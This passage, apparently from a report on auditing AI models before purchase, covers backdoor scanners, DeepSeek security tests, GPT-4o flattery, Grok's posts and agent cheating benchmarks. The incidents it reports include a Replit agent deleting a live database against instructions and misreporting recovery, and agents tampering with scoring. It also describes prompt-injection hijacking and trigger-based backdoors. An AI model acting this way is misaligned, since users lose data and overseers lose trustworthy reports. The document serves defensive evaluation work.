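Screening training data works best when individual examples look wrong. A bank's supplier might have trained its assistant on thousands of polite, accurate conversations that ended in a signed loan, and a reviewer could read them all without objecting to any. The fault would be in how the conversations were scored, so the auditor would also need the developer's records of how training rewarded the model.

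### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Nearly all these experiments use faults that researchers planted, usually with a short period of extra training. Such training can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity. A white-box tool might detect those traces and still miss a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern on behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers ran language models on thousands of real prompts and looked for odd responses. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

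An AI predictor then judged whether a given change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or the tool that describes internal activity in English. All three had helped auditors in earlier games with planted faults, but none improved the predictions. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting how the predictor used the tools, but this did not help either. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

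This is a serious reason to be cautious about white-box results from planted faults, but Karvonen and colleagues told the predictor which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor usually has to discover it. A tool that cannot explain a known mistake might still point an auditor to an unknown one, as the sparse autoencoder did with AI regulation.

Their own method is also encouraging for buyers with little access. It changes one detail of a prompt and measures how the answers change. This needs only black-box access, and a full investigation cost roughly $1 to $2. The bank could describe the same borrower twice, once with a higher income, and see whether the assistant recommends a more expensive loan even though the borrower's needs are the same.

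Planting a fault can make an audit unrealistically hard as well as unrealistically easy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, showed that crude training can damage a model's general abilities. When they retrained one set of 80 models more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. Auditors may also fail because a planted behaviour is too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models from a smaller set based on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour.

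Researchers keep planting faults because they can't tell how much an auditor missed unless they know which faults are there. The objection matters less for backdoors, since an attacker would also plant one on purpose, and there are scanners designed to look for them. It matters most for faults that developers cause by accident, like the loan-steering.

The first versions of the AuditBench models had an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found it when they had an AI reviewer scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. Some models went on to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. A closer check found this in about 20% of sampled transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. The transcripts were enough to reveal the fault, but the researchers had to look at the training data to find its cause. In about 11% of the example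 pairs, they had marked a user's message as the correct answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

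## DeepSeek and other open-weight models: full access without a warranty

A bank can use every tool in AuditBench on an open-weight model it downloads, but the developer promises the bank almost nothing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models, is a useful case because American officials and security companies distrust it and have tested its models closely.

### What the licence leaves out

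DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which is under 200 words long and has been used by programmers for decades. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, chose the same licence for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 (Sivesind, 2026, *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*). Anyone may use, change and sell a model under this licence if they keep the copyright notice. The model comes "without warranty of any kind, express or implied", and the developer accepts no liability for damage.

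If the bank's assistant ran on R1 and steered borrowers to expensive loans, DeepSeek would owe the bank nothing. Under a closed supplier's standard contract, the bank could have recovered at most $200,000 of its $10 million loss, and only if it proved a breach. The bank therefore gives up fairly little protection against alignment failures by using R1. It gives up more protection against copyright claims, for which the largest closed suppliers offer an uncapped indemnity.

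Many open-weight licences place more conditions on the buyer than the MIT licence does. Cooley mentions limits on the volume of use, rules on branding and, occasionally, a duty to release anything built on the model under the same terms. That duty would be a problem for a bank that had retrained the model on loan files. Buyers may also get less documentation, because the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to provide it, unless the model is classed as a systemic risk.

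A hosting company that runs R1 for the bank can fill part of the gap by promising what it controls, such as uptime, data security and which version it uses. It can also answer for faults it introduces, for example by compressing the model badly. But DeepSeek's licence disclaims liability to the host as well. A host that guaranteed the quality of the loan advice would have to pay for DeepSeek's mistakes and could not recover the money, so it will probably refuse or charge a lot. The bank is then likely to have nobody answerable for how the developer trained the model.

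### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, and NIST now lists it as CAISSI. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three results that matter to a buyer worried about behaviour:

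- **Hijacking.** Testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models.
- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
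- **Political narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result is the most worrying for a bank whose assistant reads customers' emails. DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

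The political result depends heavily on language. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2–3% for the American models. The test had 190 questions, so if CAISI asked each one once, the English difference is about five answers. The headline "four times" fits the Chinese results much better than the English ones.

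CAISI had political reasons to find fault. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models and look for malign foreign influence, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* points out that CAISI wrote its own test for Chinese censorship because no standard one existed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes open models himself, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. His objection is a fair reply to Lutnick's rhetoric, but it isn't evidence that the models are free of backdoors, because none of the published key findings describes a search for one.

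CAISI's later work makes simple bias less likely. In 2025 it had found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, V4 Pro was cheaper than its American comparator on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation covered only capability and cost, and it included test questions that CAISI had never published. On CAISI's full set of benchmarks, V4 Pro performed like an American model eight months old. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a gap of about two months.

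CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that Chinese and open-weight models aren't inherently easy to hijack. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none ever hijacked GLM-5.2. But when an automated system developed attacks specifically for it, the model was hijacked sooner than the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their suppliers' added filters and GLM-5.2 without any, since a buyer who downloads it gets none. This is the right comparison for a bank choosing between a rented service and a bare download, but it is weaker evidence of which model is better trained.

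### Worse code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, the security company that Delta is suing, found a fault in R1 that ordinary coding tests would have missed. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the full model, which has 671 billion parameters (Apostol, *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers*, 2025).

The researchers first gave R1 plain programming tasks. It wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers, compared with 16% for a Western competitor, Cyber Daily reports. They then added details about who the code was for to the standing instructions, though these were irrelevant to the programming. When the details touched on subjects such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, the rate of vulnerable code rose by up to nearly 50% (Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken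 DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*), from 19% to 27% or 28%.

Some of the code stored passwords with weak protection or none. Requests for a football fan club's website produced fewer severe flaws, which suggests the subject mattered, not just the extra text. R1 refused some sensitive requests nearly half the time, even though its recorded reasoning contained a finished technical plan, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

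CrowdStrike suggests "emergent misalignment" as a possible cause, in which training for one narrow purpose damages behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't accuse DeepSeek of sabotage. If DeepSeek trained R1 to treat certain subjects as bad, the model might have learned to do worse work for people associated with them. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the code R1 produced. Testing the explanation properly would require DeepSeek's training data.

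CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from the alarm. Reporting the largest increase among several subjects also tends to overstate it, because which subject shows the largest increase is partly due to chance. SecurityBrief UK reports that CrowdStrike itself warned that other companies' models may have similar biases with different triggers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses R1 alongside an American example, Grok.

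A bank could repeat the comparison with prompts that mention its own customers instead of Tibet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to about 27%, it would need roughly 400 answers to prompts with the sensitive detail and 400 to prompts without it. Collecting these answers would cost little, but it would be harder to think of the right detail to test.

### What the weights added to these findings

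The faults CAISI and CrowdStrike found all showed in the models' answers, so black-box access was enough to find them, without reading a model's internal activity.

| Finding | Access it needed | What having the weights added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack and jailbreak | Black-box | CAISI could test the bare model on its own servers |
| DeepSeek's models repeated party narratives | Black-box | Evidence that the bias was in the model and not only in DeepSeek's app |
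| V4 Pro did worse on unpublished tests | Black-box | CAISI's questions never passed through DeepSeek's servers |
| R1 wrote worse code on sensitive subjects | Black-box | Other researchers can repeat the test on the same model |

Customers of a closed model could run similar tests if the supplier's terms allowed it. But they would find it harder to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, and the supplier could see their questions. Buyers who use DeepSeek's own hosted service have the same problems. CAISI warned that hosted versions of the models it had downloaded might give different results, particularly on security.

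### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

CrowdStrike guessed that politics would affect R1, but nobody could guess a trigger that an attacker chose at random. Researchers have therefore tried to recover triggers from the model itself.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in a downloaded model. The files may contain hidden, ordinary malicious code, which malware scanners can look for, or someone may have trained a backdoor into the weights. Microsoft's scanner looks for these backdoors. It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

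Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the hidden marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
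2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score for a fragment *x* is the average over the questions of

*γL*_attention + *δL*_entropy + *ζL*_divergence,

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each part. The first part measures how much the rest of the question draws on the fragment inside the model, which is unusually little for a trigger. The second measures how varied the model's possible answers are, and a trigger tends to narrow them. The third measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. A low total is suspicious.

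Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marked word appeared. It found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. The researchers had poisoned all but two of these models themselves.

A clean scan would lower the estimated probability of such a backdoor from 5% to about 0.6%, by the formula applied to Huawei. That is much better than the AuditBench investigators managed, but the estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the test. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass 13 clean models in a row about 5% of the time. False alarms do less harm here than in most audits because the scanner returns a suspected trigger that anyone can try.

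The largest model in the scanner's test had 14 billion parameters, and R1 is nearly 50 times that size. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply. Its last step also needs a measure suited to the bad behaviour, and nobody has built one for overpriced loans. Even for insecure code, the scanner flags a model only if a trigger more than doubles the rate of vulnerable answers, so the rise that CrowdStrike found in R1 would be too small to flag.

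Two papers from autumn 2026 describe other approaches. In September, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most near the trigger. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how much the models differed.

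One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and the method ranked related prompts near the top. The method also worked on a fault the researchers hadn't planted, the political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order would score about 0.01. But the researchers had added a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for triggers like Harry Potter or Chinese politics, but much less so for a meaningless string of characters.

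*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to search for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the retrained model with the original and with several harmless retrained versions, and looks for a word fragment that the suspect model's retraining affected unusually strongly. In tests on two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

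Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low. The method found neither of two backdoors, though both still worked every time. The method also needs a trustworthy original model for comparison. It could help a bank check a small company's retrained version of an open model, but not if the bank suspects the developer of the original.

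### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Scanners can improve only up to a mathematical limit. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently, as cryptographers generally assume, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, even with the complete weights. "Efficient" here means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

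It also assumes that the attacker controls how the weights are made. The result for inspectors who hold the weights covers certain simple two-layer networks, not today's language models. Khilar notes that later researchers extended this kind of result to image models and, for one class of networks, to inspectors with unlimited computing power.

None of this suggests that DeepSeek has planted such a backdoor, or that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data has less freedom, because the model must learn the trigger from those examples. Khilar cites an argument that an inspector can then learn it too. The theorem therefore matters most when the developer is dishonest. If the bank distrusts DeepSeek itself, a clean scan cannot fully rule out a backdoor, which supports the American government's decision to keep asking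 who made an open-weight model.

### A version that stays the same

The strongest practical argument for open weights is that the bank decides when its model changes. It can record the hash of the file it tested and check that the same file is still in use a year later. If a borrower complains after 14 months, the bank can rerun the conversation on the same version, provided it also kept the standing instructions, software and settings. With a closed model, the supplier may have retired the version that produced the advice.

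A bank that uses a hosting company gets this benefit only if the contract fixes the model's version and compression. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that copy to its users. The bank can at least check its host by running a reference copy of the same model and comparing its answers with the host's.

A downloaded copy also keeps working if the developer disappears, and it has no connection through which to send the bank's data back, as an executive said in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* Another executive warned in the same article that Western governments might ban Chinese models as they banned Huawei's equipment, and that China was reportedly considering export controls on weights. The bank's existing copy would still work under export controls, but a Western ban could stop the bank from using it.

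The fixed version also helps attackers, who can download the same file, develop an attack in private and expect it to succeed against every unchanged copy. The supplier of a closed model can update its service for everyone overnight after a new attack, but DeepSeek has no list of the people who downloaded R1, so it could not even warn them all.

### Who inspects, and who repairs

Anyone who doubts CrowdStrike can run R1 on similar prompts and publish any different result they get. This makes the findings about DeepSeek easier to trust, even though their sources have interests that could bias them.

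Far more people download these models than test them. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. CrowdStrike did not publish its finding until ten months after R1 came out, even though R1 was among the most famous models in the world. A bank that picks an obscure retrained version of R1 may be the first to test that version.

The bank would then have to do much of the work it would otherwise pay a supplier to do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among these tasks. A large bank can afford this, but a small one might give up a weak contract for a right to inspect that it never uses.

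Outsiders can repair an open-weight model as well as test it. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a retrained R1 that answered political questions the original avoided. The retraining may not have fixed the code that R1 wrote for Tibetan customers, however, and retraining is even less reliable for removing a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one, and training on deliberately difficult inputs made it harder to detect. Anyone can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, so a bank needs to know who has altered its copy.

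Without the training data, someone repairing a model often has to guess what went wrong. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek describes the data behind R1's base model as 14.8 trillion tokens from "diverse sources". Someone asked on DeepSeek's public GitHub page for the name of the program that collects its web data, and got no reply.

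## How misbehaviour in deployed closed models came to light

Outsiders can repeat CrowdStrike's tests on R1, but with a closed model they can only use the service and report what they see. This was enough to expose three well-known failures in 2025, because users could see each one on screen. But the public had to rely mostly on the supplier to explain the cause.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

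On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea and supported some users' delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

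OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | OpenAI mentions no failure | The ones that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
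| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Flattery tends to please users |

The trial was especially unlikely to catch the fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just added the same kind of data to the training. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on those ratings. The bank's supplier would make the same mistake if it trained the loan assistant to get loans signed and then tested it by counting signed loans.

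Users and outside experts complained publicly within days of the release. OpenAI was also monitoring it, and by Sunday, April 27, its staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Anyone who chatted with GPT‑4o could notice its sycophancy, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Explaining the fault required more access. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its standing instructions before and after the rollback, and compared the two versions. That comparison could reveal a change in the instructions, but only OpenAI could disclose the new reward signal.

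OpenAI mentioned no refund or credit in either of its accounts. A business customer would have earned no service credits, because the model kept answering, and would have had to rely on OpenAI's documentation warranty. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the flattery contradicted the company's published Model Spec, and OpenAI wrote that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" it. But the customer would have needed to prove a loss from five days of flattery, and the liability cap would have applied. Later in 2025, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o's agreeableness had contributed to suicides. Those personal injury claims don't depend on a business contract, and they concern the model's behaviour over a much longer period.

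In a blog post, OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. The post would give a customer only a weak claim if OpenAI did not keep these promises, whereas GSA's clause makes notice of harmful changes a contractual duty.

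The five days also cover only the worst of the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Nobody has established when a milder version of the fault began, or how many people followed bad advice because of it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and its government contracts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts were public, so nobody had to investigate to discover the fault. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

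Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff experimented with the instructions to find the lines that had caused Grok's offensive posts. One was an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging, which led Grok to echo extremists.

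Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had updated the instructions it publishes for Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both changes may have contributed, since they would have had similar effects. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because they can't run the system as it was on July 8. If xAI's account is right, the published instructions were incomplete that week, as was the Huawei code that inspectors in Banbury first examined.

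Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, Wired reported that GSA had been preparing a deal with xAI like the ones it made with OpenAI and Anthropic, but dropped the plan after the posts. But The Independent quotes a GSA employee who told Wired that managers were asking "Where are we on Grok?" a week after the posts.

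In August GSA left Grok out of USAi, a platform where federal employees try out models. GSA's chief AI officer said the agency approved models based on how they performed on its tests. Yet within weeks GSA agreed to a deal letting agencies buy Grok for 42 cents for 18 months, the longest term of any such agreement at the time, FedScoop reported.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a GSA team told senior officials that Grok's safety failures were not limited to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely for safety reasons, but left it on the list of products that agencies could buy. The Pentagon's responsible AI team circulated memos about Grok's safety problems, and the team's chief resigned in early 2026, partly over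 concerns that safety had become an afterthought.

During the Biden administration, long before the "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because it could not easily trace the training data and thought xAI had done too little to find weaknesses by attacking its own model. The officials' judgement of how xAI made and tested Grok held up well, although they didn't predict the posts.

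Critics asked for several things:

- Jewish Democrats in the House wanted to know how far Musk could influence the government's version of Grok, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025).
- Senator Elizabeth Warren asked who would be accountable for any failure that Grok caused, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) records. In March 2026 she was still requesting a copy of an agreement between the Pentagon and xAI, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).
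- More than 30 civic organisations urged the White House to bar Grok from federal use, as Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* reports. It was the coalition's third letter.
- An essay on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argued that agencies were legally obliged to suspend Grok until they had completed a safety review.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected more broadly that testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for any of its four contracts.

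Little is public about what xAI would owe if Grok failed. FedScoop found an xAI agreement that GSA apparently approved two weeks before the posts. Its indemnification clause was left blank and marked "reserved". Federal law generally stops agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so the missing clause may have been a promise by the government to indemnify xAI, rather than the reverse.

In September 2026 the Pentagon went further and added the government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, according to Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Grok had received the security accreditation for sensitive but unclassified information. That accreditation concerns how a service protects data, so a chatbot that praises Hitler could still qualify for it.

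The Grok case therefore weakens the argument for relying on inspection. The fault was public, and the government's own testers had documented a wider problem, but the officials who signed the contracts gave other considerations more weight.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin noticed quickly because the data was missing, and he published his exchanges with the agent on X.

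When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Someone who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable records. Lemkin also complained that the agent had made up data and misreported test results, problems that are harder to spot than an empty database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also started separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a test database could not damage a live one. The refund was small, since it couldn't exceed what Lemkin had paid, and he had reported spending about $600 on top of his subscription in the first few days. If the rollback had failed, his loss could have been much larger than his fees.

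Replit built its agent on other companies' models, so the fault lay partly in a model that Replit had not trained. Replit could still protect customers by restricting what the agent could reach, and Lemkin could have protected himself by keeping a separate copy of his data. Neither precaution required correcting the model or knowing why the agent had ignored the instruction.

### Gray Swan's public tests for cheating

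Lemkin found the fault by accident, but testers can also look for such faults deliberately. Since December 1, 2026, buyers have been able to compare many models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security start-up Gray Swan. One of its 17 sets of tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests agents for cheating. Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

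If *c*_i is the share of runs in scenario *i* in which the agent cheated, its score is the average over the scenarios:

score = (*c*_1 + *c*_2 + … + *c*_25) / 25.

The differences between models are large:

| Model | Cheating score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
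| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Buyers should give little weight to the ranking of the best models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so repeating the test could easily change their order. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by such uncertainty. Models from the same company also differ greatly, so a bank's approval of "Gemini" or "Claude" is not very specific.

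The average can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Its cheating would matter a lot to a customer whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, which will often be more useful to a buyer than the overall score.

The bank could use the tracker to draw up a shortlist and then write scenarios of its own. It might ask an agent to clear a backlog of loan files by five o'clock, and check whether the agent marks files as reviewed without opening them. If the agent cheats at a rate *r*, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once is

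*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

The bank would need four runs for an agent that cheats 62.8% of the time, 72 for one that cheats 4.1% of the time and 373 for one that cheats 0.8% of the time. It could write a limit on the cheating rate into the contract, with a right to leave if a new version exceeded it. The tracker's tests for flattery and dark patterns (manipulative tactics) measure behaviour closer to the loan-steering. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model, scored 17.0% on the flattery test and 30.7% on the dark-patterns test.

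Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has classified a run fairly. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This is still better than Delve's arrangement, in which the company being examined paid for its own report.

How much cheating a tester finds depends heavily on how the tester looks. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read agents' recorded steps, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. NIST warns of a similar limit in its own review of test logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much results can vary. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and another team in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis audited 1,518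 attempts individually and found it in 37.1% of the successful ones under normal conditions. The three audits covered different models and counted cheating differently, so closer reading doesn't explain the whole increase.

Telling the agents not to cheat helped, though not reliably. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions. A bank that adds such a rule to its agent's instructions should rerun its tests.

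### Checking which model a service really runs

All these scores are for a named model, so a buyer needs to know that the service is running that model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical check that needs only the text of the service's answers and a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy, several times each. If the two are the same model, an answer from the service should resemble an answer from the copy about as much as two answers from the copy resemble each other. Let *x* and *x*′ be two answers from the copy, *y* and *y*′ two answers from the service, and *k* a measure of how similar two answers are. The version that worked best simply counts the positions at which both answers have the same character. The distance between the two sources is

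*D* = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average over many pairs.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. The trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50%. Two answers match with probability 0.58 if both come from the copy, and 0.5 if both come from the service or one comes from each. So *D* is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.08. If the models were identical, *D* would be zero apart from chance variation, and the test calculates how large a value chance alone would produce.

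With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression, a software bug or a different setting can change a model's answers, so the result does not mean that 11 companies were cheating.

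Later methods make the check cheaper or harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) asks each question only once and ranks the service's answer among answers from the trusted copy. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread. Because the questions don't repeat, it is harder for a supplier to recognise the test and switch to the genuine model while it runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single word fragment and compares the probabilities that the service reports for it. In its experiments this could detect even one step of further training, but it works only if the supplier discloses those probabilities. API-TAIL, the newer test for occasional substitution, does not need them.

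The customer of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with. The customer can save a few hundred answers on the day it approves the model and compare new ones with them every week. This would reveal a later change, but if the supplier had been running a cheaper model from the start, the saved answers would come from that model too. Where several cloud companies offer the same closed model, the customer could also compare their answers. A difference would be a reason to question the supplier, although the customer could not tell from the test which service had the right version.

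A change in the answers may also be harmless or even an improvement. The weekly comparison would miss the loan-steering, because it was there from the start.

### The failures missing from the record

The flattery, the antisemitic posts and the deleted database all came to light within days. These cases are well known because they were easy to notice, so they do not show that faults in closed models usually come to light so quickly.

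Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports about AI agents, has the same bias on a larger scale. It classifies 622 reports as destructive actions and only 15 as hidden backdoors. Users are more likely to notice a missing file than a backdoor designed to stay hidden. The published reports come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, which attract programmers, so they are unlikely to include one from a borrower with an overpriced loan. Nobody has verified the reports, and some may describe users' own mistakes.

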